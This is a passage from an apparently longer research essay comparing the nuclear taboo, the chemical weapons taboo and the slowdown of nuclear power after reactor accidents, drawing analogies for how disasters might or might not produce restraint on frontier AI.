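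States without the bomb had a more straightforward interest in the taboo, because they could not threaten to retaliate. By 1961 newly independent countries had helped form a majority in the UN General Assembly, which began passing resolutions that called the use of nuclear weapons a crime against humanity. The United States voted against such resolutions, but it joined the nuclear-weapon-free zone that Mexico had proposed for Latin America, which set the first legal limit on where it could use the bomb. In 1978 it promised not to use nuclear weapons against most countries that had none.

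The American government also came to treat the taboo as useful. In 1974 it abandoned a programme to develop industrial uses for nuclear explosions. Some doubted the idea would work, but the economist Thomas Schelling thought the decisive objection was that it would get the world used to nuclear explosions.

The United States was a critical state in Finnemore and Sikkink's sense. Its leaders repeatedly refused to promise never to use the bomb first, but each concession they made added a commitment they would have to explain away if they used it first.

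### Vietnam and the Gulf War

By the 1960s some senior American officials had adopted the belief themselves. President Kennedy's defence secretary, Robert McNamara, and his secretary of state, Dean Rusk, both found using nuclear weapons largely unthinkable. They stayed in office under Lyndon Johnson as the Vietnam War grew.

The Vietnam War has been the hardest test of the nuclear taboo for the United States. It lost about 58,000 troops and the war itself, against an enemy with no nuclear weapons. American officials considered using nuclear weapons. In 1967 a group of scientists who advised the Pentagon studied small nuclear strikes in Southeast Asia and argued against them, partly because the Soviet Union or China might respond by supplying nuclear weapons to the enemy, and American bases would make better targets than anything the enemy had. In early 1968 the American commander, General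 William Westmoreland, began planning for possible nuclear use near the besieged base at Khe Sanh, and Washington told him to stop.

In April 1972, President Nixon's taping system recorded him suggesting the use of a nuclear bomb against North Vietnam to his adviser Henry Kissinger, who answered that it would be too much. Tannenwald reads the exchange as a bluff between two men who did not feel the taboo personally but knew that other people's beliefs constrained them. This reading is plausible and fits how Dulles had talked in the 1950s. But North Vietnam also had the support of the Soviet Union and China, both of which had nuclear weapons, so Nixon had reasons for caution that did not depend on anyone's moral beliefs.

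A dispute over the neutron bomb in 1977 and 1978 shows the difference between the taboo and prudence more clearly. The bomb killed with radiation while doing less damage through blast and heat, and it was hardly more inhumane than the warheads the United States already had. Someone who cared only about limiting destruction might well have preferred it to those warheads. But protesters objected that it would make nuclear war look more acceptable, and President Carter decided not to build it.

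In the 1991 Gulf War, the United States faced an Iraqi army that had chemical weapons but no nuclear ones. Secretary of State James Baker later wrote that President George H. W. Bush had decided beforehand not to answer a chemical attack with nuclear weapons, although Baker deliberately let the Iraqis think otherwise. General Colin Powell recalled having his staff study nuclear strikes on Iraqi troops. The results unnerved him, because seriously damaging one armoured division in the desert would have taken a considerable number of small nuclear weapons.

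The war is good evidence of what Bush wanted to avoid, but it is a weak test of the taboo's durability because the United States won quickly with conventional weapons and gave up almost nothing by not using nuclear ones.

### Deterrence, luck or tradition

Deterrence is the usual explanation for why nuclear weapons have not been used since 1945, and it probably accounts for much of how the United States and the Soviet Union behaved towards each other, particularly after the 1960s. It explains less about conflicts in which only one side had the bomb. In her 2007 book, Tannenwald asks why the Soviet Union accepted defeat in Afghanistan without using nuclear weapons, and why the weapons so often failed to deter attacks. China attacked American troops in Korea, Argentina invaded the British-held Falkland Islands, and Iraq fired missiles at Israel. None of the three could have answered a nuclear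 strike in kind, and they may have attacked because they did not expect one.

Supporters of the deterrence view can reply that most weak countries had a strong patron, and that nuclear weapons are often not much use, as Powell's study found. A country gains little by destroying a city it hopes to occupy, or by hitting guerrillas scattered through a forest.

Luck is harder to rule out. Suppose that since 1945 there have been ten occasions on which a leader with no moral objection would have had a 10% chance of using the bomb. The chance of getting through all ten without a nuclear attack would be about 35%, so the record alone would be weak evidence against luck. If the chance each time were 30%, that figure would fall to about 3%. Nobody knows the true figures. Tannenwald accepts in her 1999 article that luck played a part, and elsewhere says the taboo might never have developed if Eisenhower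 had been president before Truman.

Her case therefore depends on records of what leaders said to each other. The complaints from Dulles and the Joint Chiefs show that a norm was limiting them, which the number of years without nuclear use could not show.

The political scientist T. V. Paul accepts that a norm exists but calls it a tradition of non-use. He argues that leaders hold back mainly because they care about their country's reputation and fear setting a precedent. They can weigh these concerns against other interests, so using the bomb remains thinkable. Scott Sagan of Stanford has made a similar argument, and thinks that a tradition, unlike a taboo, breaks easily once someone violates it. Tannenwald replies that even a nuclear attack might strengthen the taboo if other states responded with enough revulsion. But she concedes that the nuclear taboo is more fragile than the taboo on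 incest, which survives many violations, because there are few states and all of them would see the breach.

Paul's description of a "tradition" seems to fit Eisenhower, Dulles and Nixon, who worried about what others would think. "Taboo" better describes the attitudes of McNamara and Rusk. Either would count as a norm of restraint, but a tradition gives less protection in a war that a government is desperate to win.

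### What Americans tell pollsters

A strong nuclear taboo should make ordinary people refuse to consider using the bomb. *Atomic Aversion* (Press, Sagan and Valentino, 2013) tested this by asking Americans to choose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on an imaginary al-Qaeda nuclear laboratory in Syria. Both strikes would kill about the same number of civilians. When each had a 90% chance of destroying the laboratory, about a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike. The share was about two-fifths when the conventional strike had only a 70% chance, and about half when it had a 45% chance. Most people seemed to be weighing military usefulness, with a modest preference for avoiding the bomb.

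A second experiment, in July 2015, recreated the choice Truman faced. In its invented news story, Iran attacks an American warship and Congress declares war (Stanford News, 2017). The president can send troops to march on Tehran or bomb an Iranian city to force a surrender. The invasion would kill about 20,000 American soldiers, and the bomb about 100,000 Iranian civilians.

*Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (Sagan and Valentino 2017) reported that 56% of respondents chose the nuclear attack. A different group read the same story with conventional bombs that would kill just as many civilians, and 67% of them preferred the air attack. The 11-point difference is a rough measure of how much people objected to the weapon being nuclear. About 59% said they would approve if the president went ahead with a nuclear attack, and that figure hardly changed when the expected deaths rose from 100,000 to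 2 million.

Carpenter and Montgomery (2020), in *The Stopping Power of Norms*, attributed much of this to the question itself. They repeated the experiment but let people say in their own words what the president should do. Most rejected both options and wanted negotiation, withdrawal or air attacks on military targets. More than 80% agreed that civilians should never be targeted. People who had to think about law and ethics before answering were much less likely to approve of bombing the city, according to UMass Amherst's *Americans Would Oppose War Crimes in a War with Iran*.

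Carpenter and Montgomery show that the majority in favor of the bomb depended partly on Sagan and Valentino's decision to exclude every better option. But leaders in a long war may come to believe they have no better option, which is roughly what Truman said about Japan. Their reply is also more about killing civilians than about nuclear weapons.

A larger study, *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* (2026), used the Iranian story again with 2,957 Americans in autumn 2024 and varied the number of soldiers the bomb would save. When the story gave no figure for American losses, about 14% chose a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 civilians. When it said that continuing the war would kill 40,000 American soldiers, 50% did. Support was higher in 2015, when a majority chose the bomb with only 20,000 soldiers at risk. The later respondents were paid members of an online panel, divided almost equally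 between the two parties, so the comparison does not prove that attitudes have changed.

In the same experiment, support for a nuclear strike depended partly on which options people were given. Some people first had to choose between the ground war and a strike that would kill 2 million, and 27.6% chose the strike. When the researchers added a strike that would kill 100,000, total support for using a nuclear weapon rose to 40%. One respondent called the smaller strike "kind of like a bargain." People who favoured harsh punishment in other areas, such as the death penalty, were almost five times as likely to support a strike as those who did not. A norm that depends so much on presentation and temperament could fail quickly under the wrong president, because an American president can order a nuclear attack alone.

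Schwartz (2024) tested whether people would condemn another country for breaking the norm. American officials in 1950 had expected foreigners, including allies, to react worse than Americans to an American nuclear attack. In surveys in the United States and India, Schwartz varied which country used the bomb. Support was no lower when an ally or partner used it than when the respondents' own government did. Writing in Lawfare, Schwartz puts overall support between 37% and 54%, though none of the hypothetical targets had nuclear weapons.

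These experiments are evidence against the idea that the public would stop a president from using the bomb. They are weaker evidence about what presidents would do, since leaders know more about the consequences and have to live with them. The public opinion Dulles feared in the 1950s came from people thinking about fallout in peacetime, and the experiments suggest that the same people might have answered differently in a war that was killing their sons.

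### After Russia's threats

Russia has repeatedly threatened to use nuclear weapons since it invaded Ukraine in February 2022. The most dangerous period was probably that autumn, when its army was retreating. The newsletter article *We know you are contemplating the use of tactical nuclear weapons* argues that Vladimir Putin was not just bluffing and that the taboo did not make an attack impossible. It cites later confirmations of the danger, including one by the CIA director in 2024.

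If Russian leaders seriously considered a nuclear attack, they did not regard it as taboo in the strict sense. But other governments behaved as though a norm existed. The United States warned Moscow of severe consequences, China's president publicly opposed nuclear use or threats, and in November 2022 the G20 group of large economies, which includes Russia, called both "inadmissible". Ukraine has no nuclear weapons, and when its troops seized part of Russia's Kursk region in 2024, Russia fought back with conventional forces. American warnings may explain much of this restraint, but the norm could still have mattered, because without it Washington would have had less reason to treat a small nuclear attack differently from a large conventional one.

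The rules around the taboo are in worse condition. National Defense University's *Strategic Assessment 2025* (2025) puts the risk of nuclear war between great powers at its highest since the Cold War. In November 2024, Russia widened the circumstances in which it says it might use nuclear weapons, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range weapons expired in February 2026. But some of the alarm may help the people making nuclear threats. *How to Assess Nuclear 'Threats' in the Twenty-First Century* (Perkovich, 2026) warns that vague talk about nuclear danger makes it easier for them to frighten others.

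Nuclear testing has also become an issue again. In October 2025 President Trump said he had ordered nuclear tests to begin "on an equal basis" with other countries. A few days later his energy secretary said the planned tests would not involve nuclear explosions, and Putin told officials to prepare proposals for possible Russian tests. Neither country had exploded a nuclear device since the early 1990s. An underground explosion would end that habit of restraint, though it would not violate the 1963 Partial Test Ban Treaty.

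### Hiroshima against Castle Bravo

Comparing Hiroshima with the Castle Bravo test suggests that bigger disasters don't necessarily lead to stronger restraint. The bombing of Hiroshima killed at least 70,000 people at once, yet most Americans approved of it. Castle Bravo killed one fisherman within the year and helped to start a worldwide movement.

The difference probably comes from who was harmed and whether anyone benefited. The people of Hiroshima were enemies in a war that the bomb appeared to end. The *Lucky Dragon* belonged to a country at peace with the United States, and fallout threatened families everywhere, including the testers' own. An AI system that killed thousands of people while winning a war might therefore be popular with the winners, and its success would give other armies a reason to copy it.

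Castle Bravo cannot have created the taboo either. Dulles complained about the taboo five months before the test, and the 1950 petition was already four years old. The accident gave the movement a danger that people could find in their own milk. The movement's clearest achievement, a rule about where countries could test bombs, took nine years and a much more frightening crisis over Cuba.

Castle Bravo also owed some of its effect to Hiroshima. In October 1949, Hiroshima's citizens defied American occupation rules to hold the first open rally for abolishing the bomb. When the fishermen came home sick in 1954, the Japanese already knew what radiation sickness was and that the Americans had caused it before. Without Hiroshima, a similar accident would probably have looked much more like an industrial accident.

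American opinion of the atomic bombings changed slowly. Approval had fallen to 53% by 1990, according to Pew Research Center, and stayed between 53% and 59% in four further Gallup polls up to 2005. In a recent Pew survey reported by Mahoning Matters, 35% called the bombings justified, 31% called them unjustified and 33% were unsure. The questions differ, so the size of the decline is uncertain. If horror at Hiroshima had created the taboo, the horror should have come first. But most Americans still approved of the bombing long after their leaders had begun to treat another one as almost unthinkable. Tannenwald suggests that the growing stigma around nuclear weapons helped change their minds.

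The bombing of Hiroshima was probably necessary for the nuclear taboo to take the form it did, because it gave anti-nuclear campaigners their evidence and seems to have made Truman reluctant to use the bomb again. But it was far from sufficient. If Truman had used the bomb in Korea, or if Dulles had faced no organised opposition, people might now remember Hiroshima as the first use of an ordinary weapon.

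## Whether the gas attacks of 1915 created the chemical weapons taboo

No rule about atomic bombs existed when the United States dropped two of them on Japan, but governments promised in 1899 not to use poison gas, sixteen years before the first large gas attack. We can therefore use the taboo against chemical weapons to study what a disaster adds to an existing rule.

The promise came from a peace conference at The Hague. The governments that signed agreed not to fire shells whose only purpose was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". No army had such a shell, and Richard Price, a political scientist at the University of British Columbia who wrote the standard history of the taboo in the 1990s, thinks this is largely why they agreed. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) writes that delegates wanted some agreements to show for the conference, and it was easy to give up a weapon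 that nobody yet had. The declaration applied only to wars between countries that had signed, and it lapsed if a country that had not signed joined the fighting.

### From Ypres to Geneva

On 22 April 1915, German troops near the Belgian town of Ypres opened several thousand cylinders of chlorine and let the wind carry the gas into the French trenches. Chlorine damages the lungs, and men choked to death or ran. Estimates of the death toll range from under 1,000 to about 5,000.

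Germany did not apologise, and it could claim to have kept its word because the declaration covered shells and the gas had come from cylinders. Price and Tannenwald write in *Norms and Deterrence* that the Germans also called gas no crueller than blowing soldiers to pieces with artillery. Britain used chlorine that September. Both sides then moved on to phosgene, which is deadlier and harder to notice, and in 1917 Germany introduced mustard gas, which burns the skin, eyes and lungs. By a common estimate, gas killed about 90,000 soldiers during the war, about 1% of all the soldiers who died, and injured more than a million others.

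For the next three and a half years, the disaster at Ypres led only to more use of gas. Soldiers did not even agree that gas was especially horrible. Wilfred Owen's poem "Dulce et Decorum Est" describes a man drowning in it, but the soldiers in Erich Maria Remarque's *All Quiet on the Western Front* find tanks worse. Price thinks that many soldiers grudgingly accepted gas once they had masks and knew what to expect. The military writer B. H. Liddell Hart, who had been through a gas attack, later recommended gas as more humane than ordinary weapons. In 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called it "one of the most humane weapons of warfare".

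Price therefore looks for the origin of the taboo in what happened after the war, much of which was accidental. In Britain and the United States, chemical companies seeking tariffs and army gas departments trying to avoid closure warned the public that enemies would soon drop gas on cities. Opponents of gas gave the same warnings for their own reasons, so hardly anyone pointed out that gas is easier to defend against than most new weapons. The lobbyists had hoped the warnings would bring them money, but many frightened people wanted a ban.

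At a naval conference in Washington in 1921 and 1922, a committee of experts unanimously advised treating gas like high explosive, which meant banning its use only against cities and other civilian targets. The American secretary of state, Charles Evans Hughes, proposed banning it altogether. He was ready to settle for the experts' version if anyone objected strongly, but nobody did. Delegates thought the ban merely repeated the Hague declaration and a clause in the Treaty of Versailles, and they knew it would not stop anyone from preparing for gas warfare. The Washington treaty never came into force, but diplomats reused its clause in the Geneva Protocol of 1925, which still bans the use of gas in war. Price and Tannenwald doubt that governments would have agreed to any of this without the Hague declaration as a precedent.

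The declaration of 1899 probably did make the later ban easier to sign, because diplomats could claim that the ban was nothing new. But the warnings about gas raids were effective only because people remembered the war. A chemical company that predicted clouds of poison over London in 1913 would have frightened very few people. So the attacks of 1915 helped create the demand for a ban.

The Geneva Protocol still fell well short of a taboo. It allowed countries to keep gas, and many that joined reserved the right to use it in retaliation. US Senator David Reed objected that the ban would force American troops to bayonet or shell an enemy they could have blinded for an hour with gas. The United States did not join until 1975.

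### Why armies hardly used gas in the Second World War

Most governments expected gas to be used in the next war, and Britain gave masks to its civilians. Japan used gas in China, but the armies fighting in Europe almost never did. Moral scruples do not explain why Adolf Hitler held back, since his government murdered more than a million people with gas in its camps.

Price accepts that fear of retaliation, the obvious explanation, largely accounts for Hitler's restraint. Germany also had practical problems. Legro (2000), in *Why Were Chemical Weapons Not Used in World War II?*, says that many of Germany's newest agents were not ready for delivery when the war began and that the country was running short of raw materials.

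Fear of retaliation does not easily explain why the United States did not use gas against Japanese soldiers dug into caves on the Pacific islands, since Japan had no serious means of retaliating. An American general, Alden Waitt, called gas "the most promising of all weapons" for this purpose. President Roosevelt personally disliked it. Harry Truman apparently did not, and Price wonders what would have happened if the island fighting had gone on for another year or two. Fear of retaliation also does not easily explain restraint in later wars. France did not use lethal gas in Algeria, nor did the United States in Korea, although neither faced an enemy who could have retaliated with gas. Egypt, however, did use gas in Yemen in the 1960s.

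Anyone who credits deterrence must also explain why it worked for gas and not for other weapons. Britain and Germany could each retaliate if the other bombed its cities, yet both bombed cities. Price and Tannenwald answer that decades of treaties and argument had set gas apart as a weapon armies were not supposed to use, so any use of it would have seemed a momentous step.

The political scientist Jeffrey Legro gave a different answer after comparing gas with two other kinds of warfare that people of the time considered inhumane. In *Military Culture and Inadvertent Escalation in World War II* (1994), he asked why some accidents and small violations ended restraint while others did not.

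| Kind of warfare | Rule in 1939 | Early accident or breach | Response | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Submarine attacks on merchant and passenger ships | Treaty of 1930, reaffirmed in 1936 | German submarine sinks the liner *Athenia*, killing 112 people | Britain calls it deliberate and takes countermeasures | Germany attacks British merchant ships with few limits within weeks |
| Bombing of cities | Promises by both sides, no treaty | Twelve German bombers hit London by mistake, killing four people | Britain sends about 100 bombers to Berlin | Both sides bomb cities |
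| Gas | Geneva Protocol, repeated in promises by both sides | Polish troops use mustard gas, killing several Germans | German army assumes that the Polish command did not order it | Neither Britain nor Germany uses gas in battle |

Submarine warfare is the most telling comparison. Fifteen days after the gas attack at Ypres, a German submarine sank the passenger liner *Lusitania*, killing almost 1,200 people. The sinking caused enormous outrage, and submarine attacks later helped to bring the United States into the war. Governments then agreed by treaty that a submarine had to provide for the safety of a merchant ship's crew and passengers before sinking it. No norm of restraint took hold, which suggests that outrage and a treaty are not enough to create one.

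Legro attributes the difference to military culture, meaning an armed service's beliefs about the right way to fight. Hitler wanted to avoid war with Britain and the United States, and had ordered his submarines to obey the rules. But Germany's submariners had trained to attack merchant ships and never to miss a chance. On the first day of Britain's war, the captain Fritz-Julius Lemp torpedoed the *Athenia*. He said he had mistaken it for an armed cruiser, but the evening was clear and he had come close enough to see that it had no guns. British admirals, by contrast, saw the submarine as a weapon for weaker navies. That December a British submarine sighted the German liner *Bremen* and surfaced to stop and search it, as the rules required, but a German aircraft chased the submarine away. The *Bremen* was carrying troops, so the British captain could legally have sunk it without warning.

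The air forces differed in a similar way. German commanders mostly saw bombers as support for the army, and they did not retaliate when Britain began bombing German territory in May 1940. British air force leaders had believed for twenty years that bombing could break a nation's morale, and Winston Churchill was already asking about a raid on Berlin a month before German bombers hit London by mistake.

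The British and German armies both disliked gas. British officers remembered civilian chemists interfering in the First World War, and looked down on technical weapons generally. German commanders wanted to break through quickly and encircle the enemy, but gas clogged supply lines and slowed troops. Both armies therefore tried hard to keep accidents from escalating into gas warfare. In December 1943 German aircraft bombed the Italian port of Bari and hit an American ship carrying 2,000 mustard gas bombs. The raid killed about 1,000 civilians as well as soldiers, many of them through gas in the air and water. The Allies censored the news and told doctors to describe the injuries vaguely. When a German shell hit an Allied gas store at Anzio and the cloud drifted towards the German lines, the Allied commander told the German commander that it was an accident, and the German commander believed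 him.

Legro's explanation fits all seven situations he tested it on, while none of the three older theories he considered clearly fits more than three. But he knew how each situation had ended when he described the services' cultures, and all seven come from one war between Britain and Germany. Price and Tannenwald also object that armies were unprepared for gas partly because laws and public disgust had kept it from becoming an ordinary weapon. An officer in 1930, for example, had little reason to build a career on a weapon his government had promised not to use.

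The two accounts may both be partly true. Stigma can keep a weapon out of military culture, and a military that does not want a weapon will help uphold the rule against it. But the officers' complaints about chemists and supply lines had little to do with morality, and the submarine rules failed when a navy wanted to do what they prohibited. This is a reason to doubt that a disaster alone would restrain frontier AI, because the companies that would have to hold back exist to build it.

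Restraint during the Second World War strengthened the taboo, regardless of why countries held back. When US senators debated Iraq's gas attacks in the 1980s, some argued that gas must be exceptionally bad if even Hitler had not used it. Their argument was effective even though they were wrong about why he had held back. Wartime restraint also gave civilians little chance to get used to gas the way they got used to bombing. According to Price, this is why each new attack can still shock people almost as if it were the first.

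### Ethiopia, Iran and Halabja

Italy had already ratified the Geneva Protocol when it used mustard gas against Ethiopia in 1935 and 1936. It defended its actions by arguing that Ethiopia did not deserve "the rank of a civilized nation", not by claiming that gas was humane. Other governments did little to stop Italy.

After the breach in Ethiopia, some people expected gas to be used everywhere in the next war. Others correctly predicted that Europeans would treat a war among themselves differently from a colonial war. The Hague declaration had made a similar distinction by protecting only the countries that signed it. The breach therefore did not destroy the norm, but the weak response confirmed that the norm gave little protection to people outside the industrialised world.

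Iraq took advantage of this in its war with Iran between 1980 and 1988. It used mustard gas and nerve agents for years and admitted it only in the last year of the war. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, then told reporters, "You are living on a civilized continent." He said Iraq supported the general rule but had a right to defend its territory. Price calls other governments' reaction tepid and says the Reagan administration, which feared an Iranian victory, largely played down the attacks.

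On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq, with chemical weapons and killed up to 5,000 people, mostly civilians. Iran brought in journalists, who photographed families lying dead in the streets. The disaster was sudden and had a clear culprit, but no government punished Iraq at the time.

Less than five years later, in January 1993, governments began signing the Chemical Weapons Convention. It bans countries from making or keeping chemical weapons as well as using them, and requires them to destroy their stocks. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, enforces the convention and sends inspectors to check compliance. Price (2013), in a guest post for the political science blog *Duck of Minerva*, treats the convention as the world's response to Iraq's attacks.

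The 1988 gas attack on Halabja helped bring about the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it wasn't the only cause. Diplomats were already negotiating a ban before the attack, and the United States had proposed a draft treaty in 1984. The end of the Cold War then made it much easier for Washington and Moscow to give up their own stocks. Halabja fits the view that a disaster leads to restraint when a response has already been prepared, except that governments took several years to respond.

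Several Arab states refused to sign the Chemical Weapons Convention because Israel had not given up its nuclear weapons. Price and Tannenwald see even this refusal as a sign that the norm had grown stronger. Germany had defended the use of gas in 1915, and an American senator could still defend it publicly in the 1920s. By the 1990s the holdouts were arguing only about who might own chemical weapons and which other weapons belonged in the same category. In 2023 the United States destroyed the last of its chemical weapons, which were also the last that any member state had declared to the OPCW.

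### Syria and the red line

In August 2013, rockets filled with the nerve agent sarin hit Ghouta, a rebel-held suburban area outside Damascus. By the American count, they killed more than 1,400 people. Syria's civil war had already killed about 100,000, but Price points out that no country seriously considered intervening until the gas attack.

President Obama, who had called the use of chemical weapons a red line, threatened to bomb Syria. Russia then helped arrange a deal under which Syria joined the convention and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals for destruction. Price concluded that October that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Both sides in the war denied using gas, governments around the world were outraged, and only six countries remained outside the convention.

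This judgement came too early. *Beyond Obama's Red Lines* (Kasapoğlu, 2019) reports that researchers had identified 336 chemical attacks in Syria and attributed an estimated 98% of them to the forces of Bashar al-Assad, Syria's president. Most of the attacks came after Ghouta, often with chlorine, which has so many ordinary uses that no government could hand over all of it. Kasapoğlu says that Assad's planners treated chemical weapons as battlefield tools rather than a last resort, so they evidently did not regard gas as taboo.

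Other governments responded unevenly to the attacks. *Syria and the Future of the Chemical Weapon Taboo* (Edwards and Cacciatori, 2016) notes that the air strikes threatened in 2013 never happened, and that the UN Security Council could not agree on how to assign blame for Ghouta. The Council set up an investigation in 2015, but Russia vetoed its renewal two years later. OPCW members then voted to let their own inspectors assign blame. The United States bombed Syrian targets after gas attacks in 2017 and 2018, the second time with Britain and France. In 2021, OPCW members suspended Syria's right to vote.

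Price (2019) re-examined the norm in *Syria and the Chemical Weapons Taboo* and still found that it had not eroded overall. His evidence includes how other countries reacted and whether institutions continued to enforce the rule. This is reasonable, but his evidence relies heavily on what people say. Price once observed that users who would not admit to gas attacks "contributed in a curious way" to the idea that such attacks are aberrant (BackStory, *Rules of Engagement*). But a government gives up almost nothing by denying an attack. If every army used gas and denied it, the denials would still show that people recognised a norm, but the norm would not be restraining anyone.

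A better test is whether other countries copy the violator. In 2013 Price did not see many governments waiting to follow Syria, and for large nerve-agent attacks he has been right so far. Assassins, however, have used nerve agents since then. In 2017 two women smeared VX on the half-brother of North Korea's leader at an airport in Malaysia, and in 2018 Britain accused Russia of trying to kill a former spy in Salisbury with another nerve agent. The attacks in Syria weakened the norm's influence on a government fighting to survive, but they also led governments elsewhere to build better ways of catching violators.

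Some critics think defending the norm did harm. *Syria and the chemical weapons taboo*, a book with the same title as Price's 2019 article, argues that applying the taboo made the crisis worse. In his 2013 post, Price considered a similar objection, that outrage about gas protected Assad from criticism for other kinds of killing. He replied that this objection assumes other countries would have done more about the other killing if they had ignored the gas, and that he had seen no evidence for that assumption. The political scientist Charli Carpenter, commenting on the post, still worried that the reaction to gas might encourage atrocities with conventional weapons, but agreed that this was an empirical question.

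### Tear gas in Ukraine

The Chemical Weapons Convention lets police use tear gas but forbids armies to use it in war. One reason is that soldiers under attack can't tell tear gas from something deadlier and may retaliate with lethal gas. Tear gas can also drive troops out of a trench and into gunfire.

The OPCW confirmed in 2024 that someone had used CS, a common tear gas, at the front in Ukraine. Meduza's *Ukrainian investigation finds Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops, AP reports* (2026) says that Ukraine then investigated with the OPCW's help and blamed Russian troops. The inquiry covered one attack in September 2024, but UNN's *Украина передала странам — участницам Конвенции результаты расследования применения рф химических боеприпасов* (2026) reports that Ukrainian authorities say they have documented more than 14,000. That would be about eight a day since the invasion of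 February 2022. The United States has also accused Russia of using chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War.

Russia rejects all this. *Ukraine's own probe blames Russian troops for a 2024 tear-gas attack* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that Russia's envoy to the OPCW, Vladimir Tarabrin, dismissed the 79-page report as based on a fabricated post from a defunct Telegram channel. In July he had accused Ukrainian forces of using chloropicrin on 6 January and 17 April 2026, according to *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Украиной конвенции о запрещении химоружия* (Aleshin, 2026). Neither government defends using chemicals in war, and both treat the charge as damaging enough to make against the other.

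In November 2026, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to Dunya News' *Dozens of countries call on Russia to halt alleged use* (2026). Vivdych counts 35. Either figure is less than a fifth of the convention's 193 members. If Ukraine's count is even roughly right, tear gas has become a routine weapon on this front and protests have not changed that. The breach has probably weakened the norm against tear gas, which was always the least certain part of the chemical weapons taboo and has a less clear threshold than the nuclear taboo. American troops used large amounts of tear gas in Vietnam, and their government denied that the Geneva Protocol covered it.

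### What the rule of 1899 added

In July 1915, three months after the chlorine attack, German troops used flamethrowers against British trenches at Hooge, also near Ypres. Burning men alive is at least as cruel as gassing them, but no one had signed a declaration against flamethrowers in 1899, and they became ordinary weapons. Legro notes that in the Pacific the Allies found it acceptable to burn Japanese soldiers in caves, while some people thought it would be illegitimate to gas them.

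The comparison with fire supports Price's belief that the Hague declaration mattered. Because of the declaration, people could object to gas even when it was used on enemy soldiers, whereas they mostly objected to other weapons when armies used them on civilians or the wounded. But two weapons are a small sample, and gas differed from fire in other ways. Wind could blow gas back on the army that released it, and people could easily imagine it filling a city.

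Governments have also responded to gas disasters more quickly as the rules have grown. The Geneva Protocol came ten years after Ypres, and the Chemical Weapons Convention opened for signature just under five years after Halabja. Syria applied to join the convention within a month of Ghouta. The rules do not account for the whole difference, because the first interval included more than three years of war and Syria faced the threat of American air strikes. But by 2013 the treaty and its organisation already existed, so diplomats only had to persuade Syria to join.

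An early promise about AI could be useful in the same way, even if the companies and governments that made it expected to give up nothing. After a later disaster, campaigners could point to a broken promise instead of first having to argue that a rule should exist. The promise might not prevent the first disaster, just as the 1899 declaration did not prevent the gas attack at Ypres. It could also fail as quickly as the submarine rules did in 1939 if the people bound by it still wanted what it forbade.

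## How long reactor accidents held back nuclear power

Nuclear reactors resemble frontier AI more closely than bombs or poison gas do, because companies build them to sell something useful and the disasters have been accidents. The three best-known accidents were Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011. These accidents stopped the growth of nuclear power in a few countries for roughly fifteen to forty years, but much of the slowdown that many people attribute to them had begun earlier for economic reasons.

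### What the accidents did

On 28 March 1979, a cooling malfunction and operator errors partly melted the core of a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Very little radioactivity escaped, and nobody has traced a death to it. About 140,000 people left the area anyway, according to The Option Space, a newsletter that compares past disasters with possible AI disasters. Officials had contradicted one another, and *The China Syndrome*, a film about a similar accident, had opened twelve days earlier.

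The explosion at Chernobyl, in Soviet Ukraine, on 26 April 1986 did far more harm. About 30 people died within three months. AI Impacts cites a World Health Organization (WHO) estimate of about 9,000 later cancer deaths, which other researchers dispute. Doctors can't tell these cancers from other cancers, so any estimate depends on assumptions about the effects of small doses of radiation. The authorities evacuated about 116,000 people at first and resettled another 210,000 after 1990. Fallout reached Scandinavia, the Alps and Wales, but about 70% of it landed in Belarus. Belarus was still spending 22% of its national budget on the consequences in 1991, according to *The Political Economic Determinants of Nuclear Power* (Makarin, Qian and Wang, 2024).

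On 11 March 2011, an earthquake and tsunami knocked out the power that cooled the reactors at Fukushima, and three of them melted down. About 160,000 people fled. Assuming that even a tiny dose of radiation adds a little risk, one estimate puts the eventual cancer deaths at 130, which is probably too few to detect.

### Why American utilities stopped ordering reactors

American utilities had almost stopped ordering reactors before the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island. They ordered 41 in 1973, two in 1978 and none in 1979, according to Time's *It's dim now, but the future of nuclear power may brighten*. Koomey and Hultman (2011) found in *Was the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 the main cause?* that about 40% of all American cancellations came before 1979. Utilities eventually cancelled every reactor they had ordered after 1973.

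The main problem was slowing growth in demand. Americans' electricity use had been growing by about 7% a year, but growth fell to about 3% after the oil shocks of the 1970s. A utility that planned ten years ahead at 7% would have expected to need almost twice as much electricity. At 3% it would have needed only about a third more, so roughly two-thirds of the extra capacity it had planned would have been unneeded. Interest rates also reached about 20% around 1980, a serious problem for utilities borrowing to build plants that would earn nothing for a decade. Many utilities had made this worse by starting construction with as little as 10% of the design finished.

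The accident did add to these troubles. New safety rules raised costs and delayed some plants under construction, and the industry lost credibility because it had assured the public that such an accident could not happen. Koomey and Hultman think the other causes together mattered more. They point out that costs also rose in France, Germany and Britain, which had no comparable accident. The United States approved no new commercial reactors until 2012, but utilities that already had too many power stations in 1985 had little reason to order more.

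### What Chernobyl added

Chernobyl had a clearer effect. *Measuring the Impacts of Nuclear Accidents on Energy Policy* (Csereklyei, 2013) compared the reactor capacity under construction in 31 countries each year from 1965 to 2009. It found that Chernobyl reduced construction worldwide but Three Mile Island did not. In some regions, Chernobyl's effect wore off after ten to thirty years. The paper also cites an earlier study that found a significant effect from both accidents, so its result for Three Mile Island is less certain.

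Makarin and colleagues instead measured the number of reactors in operation. After Chernobyl, its growth slowed by 0.3 to 0.7 reactors per country per year across the 34 countries they studied. The slowdown was 0.7 to 1.2 in the 15 countries that were democracies in 1985 and at most 0.3 in the others.

These figures probably exaggerate Chernobyl's effect, especially in the United States. By about 1980 an American reactor took twelve years to build, so one ordered in 1973 would have opened around 1985. Utilities cancelled every reactor they ordered after 1973, so the number of American reactors would have levelled off around the time of Chernobyl even without the accident. Worldwide, construction starts had been falling since 1977.

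Another possible cause is that the industry ran out of new markets. IIIEE, an environmental institute at Lund University in Sweden, describes a study of when the 70 largest countries connected their first commercial reactors. By the end of the 1980s, every rich or large country with fast-growing demand had connected one, except a few with very large reserves of fossil fuels.

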